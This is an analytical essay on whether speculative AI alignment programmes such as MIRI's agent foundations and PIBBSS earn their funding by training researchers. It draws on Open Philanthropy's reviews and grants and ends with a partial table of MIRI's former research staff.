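# Researcher training as a byproduct of speculative AI alignment programmes

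## Speculative alignment research and the fields its researchers move to

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI, 2019) described the task as learning to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems reliably at known goals. Developers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that behaves well in the cases they checked and badly in others. Such a mismatch usually does little harm in a simple chatbot, but alignment researchers worry mostly about systems more capable than people, whose mistakes might be impossible to correct afterwards.

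A speculative alignment programme is a research effort that even its supporters think is unlikely to reach its goal, but that donors fund because success would matter a great deal. When such a programme falls short, its defenders often say that its researchers went on to do useful work in interpretability, evaluations or AI governance. MIRI is the obvious programme on which to test that defence because it has the longest record.

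### Agent foundations

MIRI's best-known programme is agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what an ideal reasoning agent is. Its researchers hoped this work would make later AI systems understandable and safe. The programme is a bet that the field lacks some basic concepts. MIRI's 2019 appeal to donors compared this to the situation of people who have no calculus and must work out that they need it. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), the agenda comes down to one problem, which is that nobody knows how to characterise good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

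Logical uncertainty is one of the problems on that agenda. For example, nobody has computed the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), so a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it assigns probability 1 to any statement that follows from the axioms and 0 to any statement they refute, and arithmetic already determines the digit. More generally, the theory requires that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, even if nobody has noticed the implication. To follow these rules, a reasoner would have to know every theorem in advance.

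This is relevant to AI safety because the output of a computer program is also a mathematical fact. An AI system deciding whether to rewrite its own code must estimate what the new program will do, since it cannot run that program on every possible case. A theory of how to make good guesses about unproved mathematics would be part of a theory of when to trust such a system's reasoning.

The research advanced one theorem at a time, and some of the theorems were negative results. A simple rule for judging a statement such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is to check case after case and let the probability climb towards 1 as long as none fails. MIRI's *Research Workshops* records a proof from July 2013 that this can backfire. A probability distribution that learns all the true statements of that form may give probability zero to some true statements with a more complicated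 form, that of "however far you count, there is another pair of primes that differ by 2".

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors got much further in *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm, which is far too slow to use, works like a prediction market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences, and a share in a sentence pays 1 if someone proves it. The defining condition is that no trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Prices that meet this condition settle near one in ten for digits like the one above, well before anyone computes them, and in the limit they obey the ordinary rules of probability.

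Garrabrant, who led the agent-foundations work, did not think it was moving fast. For the part of the agenda that includes logical uncertainty, he had predicted "modest" published progress in 2018 and later scored it as "limited". MIRI cautioned that the score covered only public work and that more of the research had stayed private than he expected. By then, MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results by default.

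Other groups have pursued similarly speculative research with different methods. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, does theoretical work on what would count as a formal explanation of a neural network's behaviour. The PIBBSS fellowship, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers from fields such as biology, physics and the social sciences, hoping that their knowledge of complex systems will apply to AI. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that scholars from MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, had joined the work on infra-Bayesianism, so people also move from training programmes into speculative research.

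### What the destination fields do all week

Research in agent foundations is much like work in a mathematics department. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), for example, includes a report titled "An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent". Researchers work at a whiteboard with colleagues, drawing on a background in logic, and can easily end a week having learned only why a proof fails.

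Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A researcher might want to know whether a language model represents the difference between true and false statements. She writes code that feeds the model several thousand statements and records its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer. Then she trains a much smaller model to find a pattern in those numbers that separates the true statements from the false ones. If she finds one, she alters it by hand and checks whether the model's answers change as she predicted. She spends much of the week fixing code and waiting for jobs to finish. The pattern often turns out to track something less interesting, such as sentence length.

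Evaluations test what AI systems can do and how they behave, and developers and governments use them to judge risk. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, a researcher has to build a practice network, seal it off from the internet, write a script that scores each attempt, and run the model many times. She then has to read the transcripts, since a broken task may have caused a failure, or the script may have wrongly counted a shortcut as a pass. She may also hire human professionals to attempt the same task so that she can compare their scores with the model's.

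AI governance is work on the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use AI. When an agency publishes a draft, researchers have a few weeks to read it, find the clause that matters and write a reply that an official can use. MIRI now does this work, and in 2024 it reported that its Technical Governance Team had commented on drafts from NIST, the US standards agency, and on a framework for AI risks put forward by four US senators. Its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also mentions a White House budget office inquiry into how the government buys AI. Some governance work is slower and more academic. *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) lists an agenda for the whole field among the main publications of Dafoe's Oxford research group, and describes the field as in its infancy.

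Hardly any of the work in these fields involves proving theorems, so a mathematician who moves into one does different work from day to day, even if the same worry motivates it.

### MIRI from 2000 to 2024

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. In the following years Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligent system would not necessarily share human morality, and the institute's main focus became how to make it do so. Much of the institute's visible activity before 2013 was outreach. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and Yudkowsky's essays on rationality drew a community of readers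 from which it later recruited.

In early 2013, MIRI decided to spend less on outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. By then it had taken its present name, handed the Summit to another organisation and spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems of safe AI would in time all become mathematical ones, as earlier puzzles about information and induction had (MIRI 2013). The change quickly raised its output. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counted roughly as much public research on safe AI in that year as in all earlier years together.

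In 2013, much of MIRI's new research happened at workshops, where the participants had jobs or were studying elsewhere. In March 2014, MIRI announced that it had hired two of them, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, as full-time researchers. *One Medical Expansion of MIRI* (2014), the text of a talk to supporters, gives that month as the start of the research team. A record of MIRI's researcher training that starts in 2013 therefore counts workshop visitors for its first year.

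In 2017 MIRI opened a second line of research beside agent foundations, seeking new foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks. The work needed programmers as much as logicians, and much of it was in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded engineers. MIRI budgeted $2.1 million for 2017 and spent about $6 million in 2019, and it expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest early funder of AI safety research, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020.

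In December 2020, Soares, by then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus. He could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others turned to new experiments.

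His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which had its own team and continued for another three and a half years. The distinction matters for the training claim because the two lines of work recruited different people and taught them different things. An employee also rated them very differently in a comment under the fundraising post of MIRI (2025). Stressing that the opinion was personal, the employee called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had come to essentially nothing.

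The abilities of the large language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 surprised some of MIRI's staff and made them more pessimistic about how much time remained. In its 2024 strategy update, the institute put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected agent foundations to yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a new focus or housing it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. The team left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers.

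### How people came into MIRI

The oldest route was the research workshop. MIRI lists 25 workshops between April 2013 and July 2018, not counting a repeated entry. Each lasted from a day to three weeks and drew between eight and twenty people. Adding up attendance would overstate the number of people involved, because the same people kept coming back. Everyone at the May 2014 workshop, for example, had attended an earlier one. The listed names may also be unreliable. The list gives identical participants for April and July 2013, but the plan that MIRI (2013) published for the April workshop includes five people who are missing from the list. The participants listed for April and November 2017 are also identical.

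In 2016 MIRI held a 22-day colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, though only about 15 were there on an average day. Many were established academics, so MIRI can hardly be credited with training them.

MIRI's summer fellowships, run with CFAR from 2015, were smaller and more intensive. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes a 16-day course for 14 people, from undergraduates to assistant professors. Four days were a CFAR retreat, two were a course on MIRI's research agenda and three were joint research, so participants spent about a working week on alignment. The 2015 course had produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers. The programme had 20 places in 2017 and 30 in 2018, when more than 170 people applied.

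From 2018 the main route was a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, again with CFAR. The workshops were invitation-only, lasted four and a half days, and were aimed at possible future hires with strong engineering backgrounds (MIRI, 2018). MIRI ran eight in 2018 and eight in 2019, and planned ten for 2020. Of the 2018 participants, one joined the staff full-time, four took internships and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others had already gone to other safety organisations.

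MIRI took nine research interns in 2018, for about two and a half months each, at a total cost of around $170,000. It also used money from Open Philanthropy to pay two people that year to retrain for alignment work.

Staff posts went to the fewest people and gave them by far the longest exposure to the research. MIRI mostly hired people it already knew. When it announced that Fallenstein and Soares were joining, it noted that Fallenstein had attended four workshops and that Soares had worked through much of its reading list before his first. Two researchers hired from Google had also attended MIRI's workshops (MIRI 2017). A programme that recruits this way gives many people a few days of exposure and a few people several years, and a count of everyone who "passed through MIRI" combines the two groups.

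To judge whether the researchers it trained justified a speculative alignment programme, a funder has to establish what the programme's defenders are claiming, then trace everyone who took part, including those who left the field. The funder then has to answer two harder questions, which are what these people learned that carried over to their later work and what they would have done without the programme. The funder needs all of this to work out how much of the credit the programme deserves.

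## The training claim and how funders have weighed it

Defenders of a programme can nearly always say that its former researchers went on to do useful work. This claim is almost impossible to disprove, because any organisation that hires bright people and keeps them for several years will have some alumni who do well. A funder can test it only after splitting it into four narrower claims, about recruitment, teaching, transfer and value for money, and deciding what evidence would disprove each.

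The recruitment claim is that the programme brought in people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. The claim fails if most participants had already settled on a safety career when they arrived, or had turned down another safety organisation to join. Application forms, old blog posts and the jobs participants held the year before often show whether they had. A funder also has to subtract the people the programme put off AI safety, who are much harder to find.

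The training claim is that participants left able to do things they could not do when they arrived. Impressive alumni do not establish this, because a programme that selects well from a large pool will have them even if it teaches nothing. MIRI, for example, turned away most applicants to its 2018 summer fellowship. If applicants who narrowly missed a place did just as well later, that would seriously undermine the claim.

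The transfer claim is that what people learn in a speculative programme is useful in the field they move to. Someone may learn a great deal about provability logic and never need it on an interpretability team. The claim would look weak if people who left such a programme for other safety work took as long to become productive as new colleagues straight from a computer science degree.

The value claim is that the money did more when spent on a speculative programme than it would have done elsewhere. The obvious alternative is a direct training programme, such as a course or fellowship whose main purpose is to prepare people for AI safety work. Even if a speculative programme recruited people and taught them useful skills, it would be a poor way to train researchers if a short course did the same for similar people at a fraction of the price.

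The recruitment and transfer claims are hard to support with the same researcher. A logician with no machine learning experience strongly supports the first, because no other safety team would have hired her, but for the same reason she will struggle to move to one of those teams later. Both claims can be true of her only if the programme changed what she could do. The defence therefore depends heavily on teaching, and a list of successful alumni is not evidence of that.

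### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI

The fullest published judgement of a speculative alignment programme dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It had found MIRI's work especially hard to assess, so it set up a long review. MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know whether one more hire would be likely to contribute anything valuable. The review is therefore relevant to training.

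Four of the five items were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. The funder had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each written paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were the outside reviewers. They did not see MIRI's result on logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the funder, reviewed that result from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it was supposed to make AI safer. The review ended with a day-long meeting between the advisers and the staff who would decide on the grant.

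Open Philanthropy and its advisers concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative, and some of the advisers thought a version of the research could be valuable if pursued well. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if developers reached transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning.

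The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks proofs, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have produced. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not MIRI had made progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' reaction is weak evidence about the research. It would also mean that the funder had no practical way to check the programme's main product, and a funder in that position is easily drawn to byproducts such as researcher training.

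Open Philanthropy compared the total output under review to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive over the same period. The four papers have seven authors in total, so the comparison is unfavourable, although some of them presumably spent much of that time on other work.

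For the teaching claim, the remark about supervision matters more than the rest of the review. Much of what a doctoral student gets from a university is a supervisor who knows which problems are worth trying and notices early when an approach is failing. If MIRI's newer researchers produced work at the rate of unsupervised students, they may well have learned at that rate too. This inference is loose, because the reviewers judged papers and nobody asked what the researchers had learned by writing them. People who work without supervision may also get better at choosing their own problems, and some research teams would pay for that skill.

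### Why the funder still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. It rejected that option because of its doubts about agent foundations, but it preferred giving $500,000 to giving nothing. Several of its reasons for making the smaller grant had little to do with training. It didn't fully trust its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had recently announced another research agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, which might turn out better. The advisers and decision-makers also broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem early and in detail.

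Open Philanthropy also supported MIRI because it thought this would add to the number of technical people who think carefully about safe AI. It guessed that MIRI generally did not draw these people away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI labs. This guess was tentative because nobody yet knew what safety work the labs would produce, and the funder preferred the labs mainly because it and its advisers had an intuition that safety research goes best alongside cutting-edge AI development.

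This was a claim about recruitment and a judgement about alternatives. The funder published no count of the people MIRI had brought in, and it did not argue that they would later do good work elsewhere. A researcher who joined MIRI and stayed for 20 years would have fit its reasoning. Anyone who cites the 2016 grant as support for training as a byproduct is reading more into it than the funder wrote.

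Open Philanthropy came closer to the byproduct argument in a list of further considerations. It wrote that MIRI had inspired, assisted or incubated a number of other researchers who seemed to be doing useful work. It added that two of its own grantees, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC (a summer programme for mathematically talented school students), had received substantial early support from MIRI. From this it concluded that MIRI might well do more good in ways that are hard to foresee.

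Some of its reservations count against the training claim. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of association with MIRI. If so, MIRI was deterring some people while it recruited others, and those it deterred, who would not appear on a list of alumni, may have had more useful skills. The funder also noted that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning, apart from one recent hire, Jessica Taylor, so new researchers could have learned little of that skill from their colleagues.

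Open Philanthropy thought there was a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000, which was similar to what it expected to give its stronger academic grantees. It did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs, and said MIRI's other benefits contributed substantially to its value. In effect the funder paid partly for byproducts, but it never said how much of the money was for researchers and how much for MIRI's early writing on alignment. To renew the grant in two years' time, it expected to need a stronger case for the research, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or new benefits "along some other dimension". A good training record could have counted as a new benefit, but nobody specified what that record would have to contain.

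### The grants of 2017, 2019 and 2020

The funder renewed its support sooner than it had planned, and on a larger scale. The four general-support grants total about $14.6 million.

| Year | Amount | Reasons the funder gave | Supply of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Uncertainty about its own assessment; researcher supply and diversity; MIRI's early work on alignment | A stated reason |
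| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | One very positive outside review of logical induction; less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly | Absent |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Pros and cons much as in earlier write-ups; amount set by committee | Only by reference back |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | The same | Only by reference back |

Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to MIRI because of the research's potential value. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety had praised logical induction, and until then Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual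 budget.

The programme officer who had spent 100 hours on the agenda published his own view the same year. He expected most of the value of the funder's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understand both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. He thought agent foundations did this significantly less well than other alignment research, because few AI researchers had taken an interest in it. He still wanted to support some of the work, because he saw about a 10% chance that a mature version of the theory would be very helpful and because other funders were scarce.

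He also held that research builds the field effectively only if it is among the most promising work anyone can think of at the time, and he ruled out using field-building to justify attractive but unpromising research. If he was right, the byproduct defence fails, because it assumes that a programme can be poor research and still be good training. The best reply is probably that agent foundations appealed to people whom machine learning did not, such as logicians and philosophically minded programmers. That supports the recruitment claim but does not make transfer any less doubtful.

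Training was among the things Open Philanthropy funded in 2019. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships among the planned activities, and the funder had made a separate $150,000 grant for retraining. Open Philanthropy did not argue separately that these activities worked or say how many researchers it expected from them.

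By then a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers was setting the amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and the funder averaged the votes. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether members valued MIRI for its theorems or its workshops. Open Philanthropy also warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to overestimate how deep its investigations had gone.

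The largest of the four awards, $7,703,750 in 2020, came with one of the shortest explanations. Open Philanthropy again wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons had not changed and that the committee had set the amount. The award exceeds what MIRI received from the funder that year, presumably because it covered more than one year. Donors can't read the growth of these grants as growing endorsement of MIRI as a place to train, because the funder stated the researcher-supply argument in full only once, for the smallest grant.

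### What a private donor counted as a cost

In late 2016 MIRI was short of money and pointed donors to several favourable outside evaluations. One donor who gave to MIRI that year, without fully endorsing its work, published reasons for and against giving. The donor thought it unfair to compare MIRI with an unsupervised graduate student, since much of MIRI's work had been framing problems that nobody had stated precisely before. The donor also pointed out that it is easier to make quick progress filling in the details of an established field than laying the foundations of a new one.

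The donor listed, as one way the donation might be a mistake, that MIRI might employ people on a less useful agenda who would otherwise have worked in a more important part of AI safety. The donor answered that MIRI's researchers often lacked the background for work closer to machine learning. That is a fair answer, but it brings back the conflict between recruitment and transfer, since people who lacked the background to join a machine-learning team in 2016 would need to get it somewhere before joining one later.

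The same donor made something close to a transfer claim in advance. MIRI encouraged a "security mindset", a habit of looking for ways a system might fail, and the donor thought the wider field might have too little of it. The donor argued that research groups share such habits most effectively by exchanging staff, so a larger MIRI would spread its perspective further. This claim is more modest than saying that MIRI trains interpretability researchers, and easier to believe. The donor still gave to MIRI, but conceded that the money might do more at an organisation with a broader recruiting role, such as the Center for Applied Rationality or 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

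### Funding basic research for the people it brings in

PIBBSS has been much more open than MIRI was in citing researcher training as a reason for funding. In a funding request, it divided its work into research, talent and field building, and put its fellowship under talent. By then it had supported about 50 researchers for three months each. It reported that alumni had gone to the UK's AI Security Institute and to safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that one of them, Adam Shai, had founded the research organisation Simplex. The request doesn't break the 50 down by destination, so it's unclear whether these outcomes were typical.

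Shai's case is strong evidence of recruitment but little evidence of teaching, because he had a doctorate from Caltech and more than a decade of research in neuroscience before he came. PIBBSS targets people between the middle of a doctorate and a professorship, who already know how to do research, and it presents this as an advantage over programmes for beginners. It directs fellows to problems in AI safety that suit their expertise and pairs theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers. The pairing is directly relevant to transfer because it supplies a skill that MIRI's staff mostly lacked in 2016.

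Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000. His main argument in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) was that it supports some research that other institutions neglect and that, though unlikely to pay off, might be critical if AI development goes badly. He also argued that the field needs "Connectors", people who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. They take years to develop, and he thought the ideal programme for them would last 12 to 24 months, compared with ten weeks at MATS plus an optional four-month extension.

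This is the most specific published argument that speculative research trains people in a way that short courses cannot, but it has two weak points. Kidd observed that the AI safety job market has little demand for Connectors and that the few who succeed usually build their own organisations. The argument therefore gives little support to the claim that speculative programmes supply existing teams with staff. A three-month fellowship is also far shorter than the training he called ideal. Kidd acknowledged that he did not know how to evaluate such research and had not examined how PIBBSS selects its applicants.

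In a reply to Kidd's post, Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until 2024, wrote that after the first two years she had not been entirely happy with its concrete research outputs. She wanted to bring theory into closer contact with experiments, and favoured giving roughly 10 to 15% of fellowship places to people doing empirical machine learning. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, also replied. He called the fellowship "largely a talent intervention" that provides a service to the field, and concluded that his own taste in research should not limit what it hosts. If he is right, funders should care more about how many fellows stay in safety work than about how elegant their papers are.

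PIBBSS's main funder has also treated it as a way of bringing people into the field. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants, totalling $1,686,290, that Open Philanthropy recommended in its programme area for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks, which means increasing the number of capable people who work on them. The fellowship's stated goal is still to find insights relevant to AI safety, so the funder was paying for both recruitment and research.

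The funder supports much more of this kind of work than PIBBSS alone, and its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. A member of the team has since argued that such work is badly underrated, based partly on a 2023 survey of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of 329 respondents, 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. University groups and 80,000 Hours came up most often.

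These results offer defenders of speculative research little support. The survey reached people who had already entered the field or were close to it, so it doesn't show how many passed through the same programmes and left. Respondents were also reporting on their own motives, often years later. Most of the programmes they named exist to recruit people, unlike MIRI's research posts. About 11% of respondents named Yudkowsky's writing, which suggests that MIRI's co-founder drew people in at least partly through his essays. The team member also admitted that they had no rigorous way to compare capacity building with direct work.

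### Claims made before and after the disappointment

The training claim is least reliable when nobody makes it until the research has disappointed. A defender can then pick out anyone once connected with the programme who now has a good job, and ignore the rest. Nobody recorded at the start what participants would have done otherwise, so the defender has to rely on their memories. The standard of success has also changed, since the defender would have cited the theorems if they had worked and now cites the people instead. If either result counts as success, the funder never has a reason to stop.

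Open Philanthropy was entitled to give MIRI credit for good effects that it could not have predicted. If careful tracing finds 20 entrants attributable to the programme, the programme deserves credit for them whether or not anyone foresaw them. But a new grant would pay for future entrants, so anyone defending it on these grounds has to say how many more to expect, and accept that a low number would count against the programme.

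About a year before the review, MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015) named as an expansion goal the recruitment of highly qualified specialists from outside the existential-risk community into alignment careers. It also counted getting people interested in its research and mission among MIRI's most important accomplishments. It made no comparable claim about transfer, so crediting MIRI now with supplying people to interpretability or evaluations is a retrospective claim. MIRI proposed to measure its success by the growth of its team, publications in elite venues and progress on the technical problems it had chosen. It deliberately avoided safety research on existing AI systems, which it considered more crowded and likely to happen without it.

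The order of events is more favourable for PIBBSS. Ammann dated the start of her rethinking to the summer of 2023. Open Philanthropy had made a $239,000 grant that March, and the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)* lists it under the funder's work on growing the community concerned with catastrophic risks. So at least the funder had an interest in people before Ammann's doubts began. It is less clear whether PIBBSS itself did. An early funding request named finding talented people as an aim, but PIBBSS wrote it about two years after its founding in 2021, around the time of Ammann's doubts.

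A funder can check whether a programme's first proposal, the budget line that paid for it and the early job advertisements mention people who will leave for other work, and whether they give a number. Open Philanthropy has a procedure that would produce such numbers. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, explained that the funder encourages its investigators to make quantified, checkable predictions before they recommend a grant. It no longer publishes these predictions, but it consults them when a grant comes up for renewal. For a speculative programme, a useful prediction might be that of 20 new researchers, at least six will hold full-time jobs in other safety fields five years later, and that at least three of the six had no plans to work on safety when they applied. Without the second number, the prediction could come true just because the programme had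 picked people who already planned to work on safety.

Levine also suggested checking organisations that mainly serve others in their field by asking the people who would benefit whether they would rather have the money themselves. Here that means asking the head of an interpretability team whether she would prefer another engineer now or another year of funding for agent-foundations researchers who may one day apply to work for her.

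## Where former agent-foundations researchers went

A defender of MIRI could quickly name impressive alumni. *AI Watch*, Issa Rice's public database of who has worked where in AI safety, lists Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Benjamin Mann under MIRI. It also lists Christiano at OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center, Leike and Krakovna at Google DeepMind, and Mann at OpenAI and Anthropic.

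Krakovna, Leike, Christiano and Mann are poor evidence that MIRI trains researchers. MIRI's *Our Team* lists Krakovna as an adviser. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) lists a paper Leike co-wrote among MIRI's publications, and Christiano reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy in the same year. Rice gives no role or dates for Mann.

The list also leaves out everyone else who passed through MIRI. In June 2024 Rice listed 185 people under MIRI, including the donor Peter Thiel, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and MIRI's office managers. Four out of 185 is about 2%, but that figure is no more useful than the list of four, because many of the 185 never did research at MIRI. Counting Thiel as a researcher whom MIRI failed to train would be as mistaken as counting Krakovna as a success.

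A funder has to decide who counts as a former researcher before looking up where anyone went. Otherwise, the funder is likely to overlook less prominent people, such as someone who spent two years on staff and then took a job at a bank.

### Whom to count

The widest sensible group would include MIRI's summer fellows, interns and workshop guests as well as its staff. The summer fellowships of 2016 to 2018 alone had more than three times as many places as there are researchers in the table below. Merging the lists would also count some people twice, because MIRI had its six summer interns of 2018 attend the fellowship and hired Ben Weinstein-Raun after he attended a workshop.

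The table leaves out MIRI's short programmes because MIRI ran them in 2018 partly to "more generally increase the number of people doing AI alignment research". They were small programmes meant to train people directly, whereas the byproduct claim is about the people who did the speculative research itself, who were mostly staff. Counting only staff leaves out anyone who went into AI safety because of a two-week course, so the table will understate MIRI's contribution to recruitment.

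The table sets a minimum length for the job MIRI offered, regardless of how long the person stayed, to exclude people who had little time to learn anything. MIRI compared its research fellows to permanent faculty and its assistant research fellows to postdocs, with fixed terms of one or two years, so both groups qualify and ten-week interns do not. A minimum based on how long people stayed would exclude everyone who left quickly, including the people for whom the programme worked worst. It would also be impractical, because MIRI announced new researchers far more often than departures.

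This section covers people who joined by the end of 2022. Those who joined later have had little time to move on, and since 2024 MIRI has prioritised policy and communications over research, so many of its newer staff joined to do other work.

The table also leaves out Yudkowsky, who as a founder can't be a product of the programme, and MIRI's research associates, such as Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy, who had jobs elsewhere. Katja Grace is harder to classify because MIRI lists her among its research staff, but she worked on AI Impacts, a separate project on the history and likely effects of AI that MIRI sponsored. Including her would add someone who still did useful work on AI risk but had never worked on MIRI's agenda.

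### How to code where they went

Each person gets one code, based on the most recent work that a source documents. The codes are interpretability, evaluations, governance, other safety work, still in agent foundations, left the field, and unknown. Someone who stays at MIRI without changing field is coded as still in agent foundations.

The code has to describe the person's job. "Joined Anthropic" isn't enough, because AI companies employ safety researchers alongside a much larger number of people who build and sell products. If a job fits two codes, the purpose of the work decides which one applies. Peter Barnett, for example, studies the uses and limits of AI evaluations to work out what part they should play in regulation, so he counts under governance.

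Researchers should be counted as having left the field only if there is positive evidence that they have a job outside AI safety. Their absence from safety organisations' staff pages is not reliable evidence, as Rice's database shows. Evan Hubinger joined Anthropic in early 2023, but more than a year later the database still listed him only under MIRI. Differences in names cause similar errors. The database lists the well-known interpretability researcher Christopher Olah under Google Brain and OpenAI and, as a separate person called Chris Olah, under Anthropic. A funder who searched for the longer name would wrongly conclude that he had left the field.

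Ideally, two people would code every case independently and ask the researchers themselves about any cases they coded differently. Nineteen emails would fill most of the gaps in the table below in a week.

### MIRI's research staff since 2013

Nobody seems to have published a census of MIRI's former researchers, so the table is reconstructed from MIRI's announcements and team pages, Rice's database and what the researchers have written about themselves. "AI" in brackets marks people who had worked on machine learning or other AI research before joining, and "safety" marks those who had already worked on AI safety. A question mark means the leaving date is unconfirmed.

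| Name | At MIRI | Main work there | Before MIRI | Next post | Post in 2026, or last report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | 2014– | Agent foundations | Mathematics degree, Vienna | None | MIRI, research |
| Nate Soares | 2014– | Agent foundations, then management | Software engineer, Google | None | MIRI, president |
| Patrick LaVictoire | 2015–2017 | Machine-learning agenda | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
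| Jessica Taylor | 2015–2017 | Machine-learning agenda | Machine learning (AI) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Andrew Critch | 2015–? | Machine-learning agenda | Unconfirmed | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Encultured AI, 2022 |
| Scott Garrabrant | 2015–2024 | Agent foundations | Mathematics doctorate, UCLA | Independent researcher | Independent, 2024 |
| Ryan Carey | 2016–? | Machine-learning agenda | Unconfirmed | Other safety organisations, order unknown | Unconfirmed |
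| Marcello Herreshoff | 2017–? | Not stated | Google | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sam Eisenstat | 2017– | Agent foundations | Deep learning, Google (AI) | None | MIRI, research |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 2017–? | Agent foundations | Logic doctoral student, Berkeley | Unknown | Unknown |
| Abram Demski | 2017–2024 | Agent foundations | AI doctoral student, USC (AI) | Independent researcher | Seeking funding, 2024 |
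| Jesse Liptrap | 2017–? | Engineering | Google | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nick Tarleton | 2017–? | Engineering | Lead architect, Quixey | Unknown | Unknown |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2018–? | Engineering | Software engineer, PayPal | Redwood Research | Redwood Research, 2024 |
| Ben Weinstein-Raun | 2018–? | Engineering | Software engineer, Cruise | Ought or Redwood Research | Unconfirmed |
| Edward Kmett | 2018–? | Engineering | Haskell developer | Unknown | Unknown |
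| James Payor | 2018–? | Engineering | Draftable, a software startup | Unknown | Unknown |
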